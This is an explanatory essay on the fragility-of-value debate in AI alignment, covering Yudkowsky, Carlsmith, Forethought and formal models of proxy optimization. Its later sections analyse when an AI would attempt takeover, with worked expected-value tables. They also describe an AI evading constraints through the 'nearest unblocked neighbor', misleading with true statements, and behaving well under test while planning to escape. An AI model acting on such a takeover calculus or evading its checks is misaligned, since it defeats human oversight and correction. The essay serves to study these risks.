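# Approximately Aligned AI and the Fragility of Value

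## The claim that human value is fragile

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence whose goals and conduct match what people want from it. An exact match may be unachievable, and a more likely result is an approximately aligned AI, whose values are close to human values but differ in some respect. For example, it might care about happiness and freedom much as people do but give too little weight to variety. Researchers disagree about whether such an AI would be good enough. Optimists expect a small error in its values to cause a small loss of value, while pessimists expect that it could cause the loss of nearly everything valuable.

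The pessimists rely on value fragility, the claim that a future optimized very hard for values slightly different from one's own will be worth little by one's own values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with this use of the word "fragile". Such extreme optimization means searching so widely, and steering so strongly, that the result lies near the maximum of the goal pursued. An extreme optimizer of pleasant gardens, for example, would consider every possible arrangement of the matter within its reach, whereas a person who wants a pleasant garden plants a few flowers. "One's own values" usually means values on reflection, the values someone would endorse after ideal thought and information.

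Fragility matters most for a sovereign AI, one that people trust to steer the future by its own values, without accepting human correction. Yudkowsky's standard for such a system is that it "wants exactly what we extrapolated-want", where "extrapolated" refers to what we would value on reflection. A corrigible AI follows instructions and accepts correction and shutdown even if its values are imperfect, so people can still fix a mistake. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would, on the usual plan, take control of the world in a way that humans could not reverse. The claim that value is fragile is about how good the world would be after such a takeover.

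### Three imagined minds

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that any future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" will contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticize and revise their morals.) He says a full defense would have to cover about three quarters of everything he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. The essay mostly states and illustrates the conclusion.

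Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with three minds, each of which has nearly all of human value but lacks one piece. The first lacks boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. The second has the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

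"Not every single blow will shatter all value", Yudkowsky writes, but more than one possible blow would. These cases support the claim that some omissions would be fatal. Others might do only partial damage. For example, a future without a sense of humor might be poorer and still well worth having. The essay's opening thesis is the much broader claim that any future without detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky has sometimes defended something close to this. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if one took an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI made from it would fall off rapidly. The three minds do not establish that, because each loses a whole dimension of value rather than undergoing a small random change.

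Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could repeat one experience forever, contrary to the common first reaction that none would be so foolish. His argument depends on the difference between instrumental value, which a thing has because it helps to get something else, and terminal value, which it has for its own sake. Any capable agent has an instrumental reason to explore, because new options may turn out better than old ones. Once further search is unlikely to be worthwhile, the agent best serves its goal by exploiting the best option it has found. People still want novelty after that point because they happened to evolve that way. An agent without this desire makes no error by its own standards, so it has no reason to rewrite its goal.

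Yudkowsky also responds to cosmopolitans who would be content for beings with goals utterly unlike ours to inherit the galaxy. He shares their taste, and thinks that if things go right, the future will hold a civilization of strange beings whose life stories no human could understand. But he argues that the wish for a strange and wonderful future is itself a human value, and that if no powerful agent holds it, no one will act to bring such a future about. In that case he expects, "with very high probability," a dull universe tiled with something like paperclips. This reply is stronger against people who assume a wonderful future will arise without anyone aiming for it than against those who think many artificial minds would be conscious and would enjoy their odd pursuits. The latter view depends partly on facts, for which Yudkowsky refers readers to the earlier posts.

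### Phone numbers and phone books

Yudkowsky gave the claim its best-known analogy in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that a goal system that is 90% right does not yield 90% of the value, just as correctly dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number does not reach a person who is 90% similar to him. Building a Friendly AI, his term for one that is good for humanity, is therefore "more like a satisficing threshold" than a series of 10% improvements. This is somewhat reassuring, because a design can pass a threshold without being perfect.

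The same post distinguishes fragility from two related ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The complexity of value thesis is that even idealized human preferences take a great deal of information to describe, so a randomly generated goal would almost certainly not match them. One can accept both and still reject fragility, because a long description may tolerate errors, just as a novel with a misprint on every page is still recognizable.

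Whether values behave like a phone number depends on how their parts combine. They could instead be like a phone book with ten entries, where losing one number leaves the other nine working. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of the ten things that matter. A future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the last is worth 0.9 if its overall value is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product.

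Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-run future, offers one model of this fragility in *No Easy Eutopia*. The model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, so a single flaw could undo an otherwise great future. A world of happy and free clones could fall far short of ideal, as could a world of diverse but engineered drones. In a toy version with five independent factors, each takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand reaches 0.48.

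Even so, multiplying the scores only partly supports the phone number analogy. Lowering one of ten perfect scores to 0.9 reduces the product only to 0.9, but lowering all ten to 0.9 reduces it to about 0.35. Under this model, omitting a value completely reduces the product to zero, while slight errors do serious damage mainly when there are many of them. The 2013 post does include one difference of degree, an alien species that shares almost all human values but is much less prone to boredom. Yudkowsky suggests that it might devote most of its computing power to replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colors. This would happen only if the aliens' other desires almost completely outweighed their weakened dislike of repetition, which depends on how hard they optimize.

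### From "not optimized" to "worthless"

Yudkowsky's underlying principle is that valuable things appear because some agent that values them acts to create them. This implies that a future steered by other goals will not be optimized for human values. More argument is needed to show that such a future will be almost worthless, because people also value things that nobody arranged to please them, such as mountain ranges.

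The missing premise is that a good world takes matter and energy, which most other goals would put to a different use. MIRI lists a version of this among its five theses: someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy beings needs matter and energy, and so does someone who wants paperclips. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would have a use even for the matter in mountains.

The premise does not hold in every case. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can make it and leave everything else alone. The premise also depends on who judges the outcome. Someone whose ethics is wholly about preventing suffering might find a universe of paperclips quite acceptable, since paperclips do not suffer.

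An approximately aligned AI is a harder case for the pessimist than either kind of paperclip maker, because its goal already calls for much of what people want, so its use of resources overlaps with ours. The pessimist must also show that the AI could satisfy its goal with fewer resources by leaving out what people care about. This is plainly true of the mind that values feelings without their objects, because producing the feeling of having helped a friend takes fewer resources than producing a friend, a problem and some help. It is much less obvious for other small differences, such as a preference for somewhat larger cities.

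### Other people's best futures

The general form of value fragility applies to any two agents, A and B, human or machine, whose values on reflection differ slightly. By default, a future optimized intensely for A's values will be quite low in value by B's.

The claim that value is fragile differs from the claim that minds which start out slightly different will end up with different values on reflection. Suppose Ana thinks a life of convincing illusions is as good as a real one, and Ben disagrees. If long reflection would bring Ana round to Ben's view, their small initial difference would disappear. Value could still be fragile, because a future optimized for Ana's original view might be worthless by the view they would then share. Or suppose that even after long reflection Ana wants a future with more music and Ben wants one with more mathematics, but each would rate the other's ideal world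 nine tenths as good as their own. In that case their values have not converged, but value is not fragile. The alarming case is the one in which reflection leads to different values and value is also fragile.

In Carlsmith's view, that case could include ordinary people. Some of his friends endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss or blissful illusion, which Yudkowsky offers as examples of ruin. If they would still endorse them on reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers relative to Yudkowsky. Utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which exact pleasure is best, and each faction would then fill the universe with a kind the others consider inferior. Taken further, the same logic implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, whose values may have shifted a little after a book or a love affair. Carlsmith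 does not accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But he worries that the premises imply it unless someone adds something to block the inference.

Human similarity might explain why differences in values between people are harmless while those between people and AIs are not. People share bodies, genes, cognitive architecture and ways of growing up in a culture, and AIs do not share these with us. Carlsmith grants the similarities but replies that nobody has shown they are enough. The theoretical case for fragility draws on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (a goal that stands in for the true one and agrees with it imperfectly) to diverge from the true goal once it is optimized. As Carlsmith states it, that case sets no minimum size for the difference. He also offers an example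 that counts against the similarity explanation. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness against suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, are alike in biology, thinking style and even the blogs they read. Yet taken to the extreme, one group seeks a universe full of bliss and the other an empty one.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) goes further toward accepting fragility among humans. It argues that present moral agreement is a poor guide to future agreement, because so much of it concerns goods such as health and wealth that serve almost any goal. People have also done very little reflecting so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set out from one spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who became classical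 utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The paper concludes that the remaining disagreements would probably make each side's ideal future lose most of its value in the other's eyes.

A future that loses "most of its value" can still be very good, because Forethought measures a future against the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only about one part in 20 billion of the best future's value, since there are so many other galaxies. Yet it could contain a vast number of wonderful lives, which would make it much better than Yudkowsky's dull universe, whose loss nobody would mourn. Another person's ideal future might likewise fall far short of one's own and still be very good, which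 makes the comparison between people and paperclips somewhat less troubling.

Forethought also suggests that both sides of the disagreement could get almost everything they want if people with ordinary tastes took the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, took the other galaxies. Partly because of considerations like these, the philosopher William MacAskill has raised his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1% to between 5% and 10% of what it might be.

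The comparison with humans is a problem for the pessimist. Either most people's ideal futures are nearly worthless to one another, which is hard to believe, or some degree of similarity is enough, and whether an AI could have it is an open question. Human history is only weak evidence, because laws and rival powers have mostly kept people with different values from remaking the world, and no one has ever had control of whole galaxies.

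Imagined minds also cannot show how similar a trained AI's values would be to ours. Yudkowsky's examples show that a mind could conceivably share most of our values and still produce a worthless future, so similar values do not by themselves guarantee a good outcome. But he chose which value each mind lacks, and Carlsmith reports that the researcher Katja Grace has objected that these are rather specific ways of being slightly different. Training might blur many values a little without deleting any. It might also produce an error that none of the three minds has, a value that works well in familiar situations but fails in situations unlike those the model was trained on (out-of-distribution). Which of these errors is likely depends on how training works, which the thought experiments do not address.

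## When a small difference in values becomes dangerous

How much damage a wrong value does depends on the size of the error, how hard the AI pursues that value, who else has power, and whether the AI takes over. Carlsmith (2024) examines these factors in *Value fragility and AI takeover*. The essay does not settle whether value is fragile, but it helps separate the parts of the pessimists' case that depend on fragility from the parts that do not.

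### How hard the AI optimizes

One AI might want as many paperclips as possible. Another might want to be helpful, harmless and honest, as AI developers hope their assistants will be, but have slightly wrong concepts of all three.

The paperclip maker would be a problem even if it made only a moderate effort, since making paperclips produces almost nothing that people value. But its values are very different from ours, and Carlsmith worries that picturing misaligned AIs this way makes fragility look more plausible than it should. The second AI is a better test. Suppose its concept of harm gives a little too much weight to hurt feelings. It would write overcautious emails as an office assistant, but if it rebuilt the whole world to be as harmless as possible, it might put an end to criticism, competition and most romance. Carlsmith thinks the case for fragility does depend on AIs going to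 some extreme like this, but how extreme they must be, and for which differences in values, is an open question.

Extremity matters because agents with similar goals tend to agree about ordinary choices and disagree about unusual ones. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarians want the highest average. As long as the population is fixed, they rank every policy the same way, because the average is the total divided by a constant. Once they can create new people, they may want very different worlds. The total utilitarian might fill galaxies with people whose lives are merely good, while the average utilitarian might prefer a small population of ecstatic people.

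Carlsmith sketches a general argument from this pattern, which is called extremal Goodhart. An extreme optimizer searches a far larger space of options than the one in which the right goal and the slightly wrong goal agree. If the agreement breaks down completely in the larger space, we can infer nothing about a world's value by the right goal from its being the best possible by the wrong one. We should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. But the agreement may not break down completely. Two goals that both include friendship might remain correlated even at the extreme, and Carlsmith himself thinks the argument is too imprecise to show when value is fragile.

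We also don't know whether a powerful AI would optimize so hard. On the standard view, any superintelligence with goals would pursue them to an extreme. But the paperclip maximizer has several features that don't follow from intelligence. It values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, it cares about the entire future of the universe, and it has only one goal. Another AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%, or it might not care about anything beyond next week.

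Some researchers have tried to describe agents that deliberately optimize less, under names such as "soft optimization" and "low impact agents". When we suspect that a goal is slightly wrong, stopping short of its maximum offers some protection against the error, though it makes the future worse if the goal turns out to be right.

### Whether many agents would help

People who discuss fragility usually imagine a single AI that nobody can keep in check. Many people find the worry less convincing when power stays divided among many agents, even if none of those agents shares their exact values. Carlsmith takes this intuition seriously but has not found a strong argument for it.

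One reason for doubt is that capable agents might bargain, merge their goals and act as a single agent whose values still differ from yours. Or they might divide the universe and each optimize its own part. If one AI with slightly wrong values is as bad as a paperclip maximizer, then dividing the universe among many such AIs is as bad as filling one region with paperclips and another with staples. A larger group is more likely to include an AI that shares your values, but this remains unlikely if the match must be exact.

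Replying to Carlsmith, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that much of what people value is prosocial, and that agents who have to live with one another will reward prosocial behavior. A variety of viewpoints also makes it less likely that everyone will neglect the same important thing. On this view, value is only "kind of fragile", and it helps to have several attempts to get it right. The argument is most convincing for agents that need each other, because those who could each retreat to a private galaxy would have less reason to behave well.

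In another reply, Matthew Barnett compared an entirely selfish person with everyone else on Earth. The rest of humanity is billions of times more powerful and has different values, yet it usually lets such a person live in peace and keep some property. Barnett hopes that misaligned AIs would treat humans the same way. The selfish person keeps a small share of the world, whereas Carlsmith asked about a future in which your values have no power at all. Barnett's hope may be the more practical one, since people will begin with property and legal rights. But laws and moral norms protect the selfish person, and AIs would have to keep respecting them when humans were far too weak to enforce them.

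### An AI that cares what others want

An AI could also avoid the problem by giving some weight to other people's values, whatever they are. Carlsmith calls this "niceness". A nice AI with odd tastes would still spend some of its resources on what we want, so its ideal future would be at least partly good for us.

How good an outcome is depends on how much we want. If an AI kept 99% of the universe for its own projects and gave people the rest, someone who wanted a flourishing civilization in one galaxy would get almost everything they hoped for, while a total utilitarian would get about 1% of what they hoped for.

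The weight also has to be large enough to affect what the AI does. Carlsmith might wish to be nice to every ant, other things equal, and still never act on that wish because other priorities always come first. The AI also has to understand what being good to us involves, without mixing in its own preferences. An AI that wanted people to be content but didn't care much whether they were free could be nice in a way that few of us would welcome. In his 2025 essay on human-like motivations, Carlsmith has some sympathy for the worry that niceness is itself a narrow target, which an AI optimizing hard for it would have to hit almost exactly. In that case, the problem of fragility would apply to niceness too.

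### Why an AI would take over

So far we have assumed that one or more AIs already control the future. Fragility's most direct role in the argument for AI risk is to explain why such a future might be worthless to us. It may also explain why an AI would take over, but Carlsmith argues that this depends on how easy takeover would be.

His analysis draws on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), in which he treats the decision as a choice between the AI's best plan for taking over and its best plan that doesn't involve takeover. Five factors bear on the choice. In a later essay, Carlsmith applies much the same framework to an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, and her case makes the factors easier to grasp:

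- Non-takeover satisfaction is how much the AI values its best alternative to takeover. For the employee, this is how content she is with her job and salary.
- Ambition is how much it values the situation it would be in after succeeding. The employee would have $10 million but would have to live abroad under a new identity.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. The employee would have to lie and steal.
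- The probability of success is the AI's own estimate. The employee thinks her chances are about even.
- Failed-takeover aversion is how bad it would be to try and fail. The employee might get caught.

Suppose first that an AI could take over with almost no risk and by many routes. It could then ignore the possibility of failure, and if it objected to lying or killing, it could choose a route that involved neither. Its decision would depend only on whether it would gain something. An AI that expected a human-run world to give it 99% of what it wanted could still take over for the remaining 1%. Even a very virtuous AI might take over for good ends, unless it objected to takeover as such, perhaps because it valued fairness and pluralism. The argument for expecting an AI to take over when doing so is easy therefore does not depend on value being fragile.

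The argument depends heavily on the takeover being easy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith observes that this plan would look much less attractive if there were even a 1% chance that people would respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip.

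When a takeover might fail, the AI's decision to attempt one depends partly on how much it stands to gain. Fragility also matters here because it can apply in both directions. If humans used superintelligent machines to optimize the future for their own values, the result could seem as bleak to the AI as a universe of paperclips seems to us.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the AI has no inhibitions and values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and a human-run world at *v*. If its chance of success is *p*, the expected value of an attempt is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the AI attempts takeover when *p* is greater than *v*.

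| Chance of success | Human-run world worth 0.99 to the AI | Human-run world worth 0.1 to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Attempts takeover, for an expected gain of 0.009 | Attempts takeover, for an expected gain of 0.899 |
| 0.5 | Does not attempt it, since it would expect to lose 0.49 | Attempts takeover, for an expected gain of 0.4 |

When success is nearly certain, both AIs attempt a takeover. At even odds, only the AI that sees little value in a human-run world does. In this example, fragility changes the decision only when the chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.99.

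An AI may also dislike what it would have to do to take over. Suppose this makes even a successful takeover worth only 0.98 to it. At a 99.9% chance of success, an attempt is then worth about 0.979, so the AI that values a human-run world at 0.99 would not try. The other AI would still try unless its scruples reduced the value of a successful takeover by about nine tenths. The more an AI values a human-run future, the weaker the scruples it needs to be safe. Someone who expects takeover to be easy would reply that an AI with enough ways to take over will find one it doesn't object to.

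People might also make takeover less attractive by offering the AI a better alternative. If they could credibly promise it a share of the future, and this raised the value it placed on a human-run world from 0.1 to 0.6, it would no longer attempt a takeover with even odds of success. In a reply to Carlsmith's framework, Barnett argued that an AI could sell its labor, get rich legally and buy a huge number of paperclips without the losses and risks of a war. Another reader thought a human-run world would be worth close to zero to such an AI. This reader expected almost no overlap in values and doubted that people could make the necessary promises work.

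Even without a deal, the human-run world might be better for the AI than the fragility of value suggests. It may contain many competing groups, in which case the pessimist has to show that value is fragile there too. An AI with short-term goals might not care what humans eventually do with the galaxies. Taking over would also be worth less to the AI if it needed many other AIs to help, because it would have to share what it gained with them.

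### An AI that doesn't have to be exactly right

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts that value is fragile but denies that this dooms us. The essay is partly a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behavior in training. They think such an AI would most want a world that is worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent one could take over and create it.

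Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives are strange, and he grants that value is fragile when an AI has long-term goals, so he concludes that current techniques are unfit for building a sovereign AI. But he doesn't think we should try to build one. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, which would make them corrigible, and he thinks this goal leaves room for much more error.

A sovereign AI looks for the outcome that its values rate highest, so its search will tend to exploit any flaw in them. A corrigible AI, as Carlsmith imagines it, uses its principles to filter actions. For example, it rejects any action that would be a lie, but it doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number it tells. It would refuse to lie now even if it could predict that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. In the same way, it would obey an instruction to shut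 down even though it could obey no instructions afterward. Carlsmith compares filtering actions to picking out the photographs that contain a cat, which probably takes a less exact concept of a cat than making the most catlike image possible.

He describes two AIs. One cares about honesty and is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. The other cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior throughant training and testing but differs from honesty in some other cases. If an AI were filling the universe with schmonesty, we might well regret the difference. But if an AI merely refuses to do anything unschmonest, the difference is dangerous only if it permits a lie that would help the AI seize power. Two honest people may disagree about whether a tactful silence is dishonest, yet both would refuse to forge a will. Even where honesty and schmonesty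 diverge, the AI might only do something strange, without trying to take over the world.

To defeat this reply, a pessimist would have to show that corrigibility is fragile too, meaning that an AI with slightly different principles would probably still make a catastrophic grab for power in the real world, even if it behaved identically in every test. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen an argument for this comparable to the arguments for the fragility of value.

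Yudkowsky no longer rests his case mainly on the fragility of value. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that the book "does not go very hard" on the old thesis because current technology is too poor to produce an AI whose values are only slightly off. He expects that an AI will get some values roughly right on its training examples, but that what it would most want beyond them will be very different from what its makers hoped. So part of the disagreement is about whether we will get an approximately aligned AI at all.

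### How a filter could fail

The most serious difficulty Carlsmith himself raises is that people will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making a company profitable over ten years. An AI that is good at this but refuses to lie will look for other ways to get what it needs. It might mislead people with true statements, or build a second AI that lies on its behalf. If its designers forbid those too, it will look for the next best option. Researchers call this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor".

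This weakens the contrast between filtering and maximizing. Even if the AI never tries to be as schmonest as possible, it still searches for profitable actions that schmonesty permits, and it may well find them where schmonesty differs from honesty. Part of Carlsmith's answer is to restrict the AI's opportunities as well as its motives, since blocking a few routes to power is easier than blocking a great many. One reader objected that corrigibility originally meant a system whose plans and constraints don't conflict in this way. The reader would rather give the AI the goal of empowering the people it works for, so that its planning ability helps keep them in control.

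Constraints also need the right weight. If an AI is only somewhat reluctant to lie, it may decide that taking over the world is worth a lie. If its reluctance is absolute, it may fixate on the tiny chance that something it says will count as a lie, and be useless for ordinary work. Two absolute prohibitions can also conflict, leaving no permitted action. Carlsmith's best guess is that constraints should have a large but finite weight. By the earlier calculation, the weight needed depends on how much the AI would gain from takeover, so fragility is still partly a problem for a corrigible AI with long-term goals of its own.

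Finally, the AI's good behavior may fail in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have many more options. They compare this to human evolution, where a desire for sex reliably led to children until people invented contraception. Carlsmith replies that developers could raise an AI's abilities only while it had no real opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. The change from testing to real use might then be fairly small.

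Such testing is much less informative if the AI is only pretending. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that an AI caring only about reward would behave well while people could control it, and stop once it could escape. Carlsmith worries about this too. He thinks smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives might turn down power, but that relying on them to do so would be extremely dangerous and we should try very hard to avoid it.

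### How strong the pull toward power is

A filter only has to be strong enough to withstand the temptation the AI faces. Pessimists expect that temptation to be strong because of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the takeover argument needs a much stronger claim, that many agents would not only find power useful but would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

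Some researchers have tried to prove that AIs would seek power. The best-known results, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), concern an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so shutting down gives it fewer options than the alternatives. If you shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, then, roughly speaking, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor keeping options open as favor shutting down.

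Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that shuffled versions of those rewards are a poor guide to what it will do. If it gives shutdown a reward of 3 and no other state more than 2, it will shut down. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting method, most reward assignments would favor Dreamland if it were large enough. It seems implausible that AIs could be made safe so easily, which suggests that counting reward assignments is a poor way to predict how sophisticated agents behave. The theorems are also limited to preserving options and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

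The objection seems especially apt for an approximately aligned AI because training, unlike a random shuffle of rewards, aims to make the AI's values resemble ours. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that it would need a far more serious fault to threaten humanity, such as caring much too little about human disempowerment. Someone who expects takeover to be easy could answer that even this AI would gain a little from ruling the world. But that answer works only if the AI doesn't also care about people governing themselves. If it does, even a takeover without effort or risk would sacrifice something it values, and a little more tea drinking might not make up for that.

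## Mathematical models of almost-right values

Whether a small error in an AI's values is dangerous depends partly on what "small" means. When Katja Grace questioned the fragility argument, the researcher John Wentworth replied that we don't know how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions that a person finds similar may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. Alex Turner added that the damage depends on what the AI does with its values, including how hard it optimizes. Anyone who builds a mathematical model has to settle both points. A small error is provably harmless under some definitions of distance but can be fatal under others.

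### Close everywhere

Suppose the AI's rating of a state of the world never differs from ours by more than *e*, whatever the state. Write *f* for human value and *g* for the AI's, and let *x* be the state people would rate highest and *y* the state the AI would rate highest. Then

*f*(*y*) ≥ *g*(*y*) − *e* ≥ *g*(*x*) − *e* ≥ *f*(*x*) − 2*e*.

The middle step holds because the AI values *y* most, and the other two follow from the limit on the difference. So if an AI maximizes its own values perfectly, people lose at most 2*e*. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of at most 0.01 leads to a loss of at most 0.02, however hard the AI optimizes.

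Extreme optimization is therefore not enough to turn a small error into a disaster. But this holds only if the error is small in every possible state, including those nobody has ever seen, which is a demanding condition. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom does not meet it, because that mind would rate an endlessly repeated experience near 1 while we would rate it near 0. That makes *e* close to 1, so the limit guarantees nothing.

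### Close almost everywhere

Developers can compare an AI's judgments with human ones only on a sample of situations, so they can usually establish at most that the two agree in nearly all situations. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross and colleagues, proves that such an AI can still bring about the worst possible outcome. In its simplest example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one makes a needless turn, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The AI agrees about the first three outcomes but rates the crash 1.0.

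The paper uses a formula called the Boltzmann optimizer to represent optimization of increasing strength. Each outcome *x* starts with a probability *p*(*x*). The AI multiplies this by exp(*k* × *g*(*x*)), where *k* is its optimizing power, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *k* = 0 nothing changes. As *k* grows, the outcomes that the AI rates highly become more likely at the expense of the rest. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the formula gives these results:

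| Optimizing power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the AI shared our ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

A far smaller fraction of wrong ratings than one in four could do the same harm. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and a single wrong rating among them could be enough. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it harder and harder drives expected human value to its minimum. They prove that if the number of states is finite and people rate none of them as perfect, only complete agreement with human ratings guarantees that a proxy is not catastrophic. There is more room for error if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy would then have to give wrong ratings to all of those states as well as to one terrible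 state.

A more general theorem covers worlds that vary continuously, such as a box in which a fixed number of atoms can take any positions. However strict the test, some catastrophic proxy will pass it. To construct one, we start with human values, lower the highest ratings slightly, and add a thin spike at the worst state, so that the AI rates it 1. We can make the spike so thin that random tests almost never land on it. A strong enough optimizer will still reach that state, because no other state is rated as highly.

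The rarity of the spike gives little protection. Suppose, for simplicity, that people and the AI both rate every ordinary state 0.9, and that the spike starts with a probability of one in a million. By the Boltzmann formula, the AI is more likely than not to end up in the spike once *k* passes about 138. If the spike starts at one in a trillion, the threshold only doubles, to about 276.

### A missing value

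An AI might also ignore something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources for something in its goal, and achieve more of its goal.

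The harm from leaving some values out of a system's objective depends on how low those values can fall. The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four scores, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. If no score can fall below zero, a system that maximizes only revenue and engagement scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.1, or 71% of the best possible value.

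Optimizing an incomplete goal can cause unlimited losses only if attributes missing from the goal have low floors, meaning that they can fall very far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state a condition called compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete goal, every missing attribute and every level of value, however bad, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimization eventually brings the world to that level or below.

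In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives a simpler example of how much the floor matters. The value of the world is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources keep 2^happiness + 2^beauty at or below 20. The highest possible total is about 6.6. An AI that cares only about happiness will raise it to about 4.25 and let beauty fall to its floor of zero, for a total of 4.25. If beauty could instead fall to −100, the AI would take it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the total would be about −96.

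If values multiply, as in Forethought's model, an outcome can be worthless even if no value can fall below zero. The recommendation system's zeros for diversity and well-being would make its total value zero.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it does not imply that optimizing an incomplete goal makes things worse. In the example with a floor of zero, a world that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty ends up slightly better off, with its total rising from 4 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong because it never holds when there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet an incomplete goal can clearly do harm in such cases.

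Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the AI's goal is above its floor today, and any possible world in which that attribute fell to its floor would be worse than the present one. In that case, optimizing the incomplete goal must eventually leave us worse off than we are now. Suppose the recommendation system starts with scores of 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement, 6 for diversity and 6 for well-being, a total of 18. Without any diversity, the best possible total is about 17.3, so optimizing any goal that leaves out diversity will eventually take the total below 18. Actual Balance is plausible for anything we value a great deal. But it implies only that the future would be worse than the present, which is much less than the pessimist claims.

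The same model suggests some remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds the missing attributes constant, any progress on a suitably chosen goal is a real improvement. If people can also keep changing which attributes the goal mentions, the process converges on the best possible world. Neth replies that people use incomplete goals because they can't measure everything they care about, but these remedies seem to require that they can. A more modest policy, stopping the AI when things start to get worse, works only if people notice in time and the AI is corrigible enough to let them stop it.

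### Every value present but weighted wrongly

Suppose an AI cares about everything that people care about, but in different proportions. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant whose AI cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. The budget is fixed, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. The AI won't waste anything, so it will end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where it cannot improve one attribute without worsening another. They prove that an AI of this general kind can drive human value down to a given level exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad. For the restaurant, one such point is serving as many meals as possible, regardless of whether anyone enjoys them.

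This theorem places no limit on how wrong the AI's weights can be, but mild errors can do much less harm. If the recommendation system gave revenue and engagement twice as much weight as diversity and well-being, it would score about 6.3 on each of the first two and 3.2 on each of the others, for a total of 19 out of 20.

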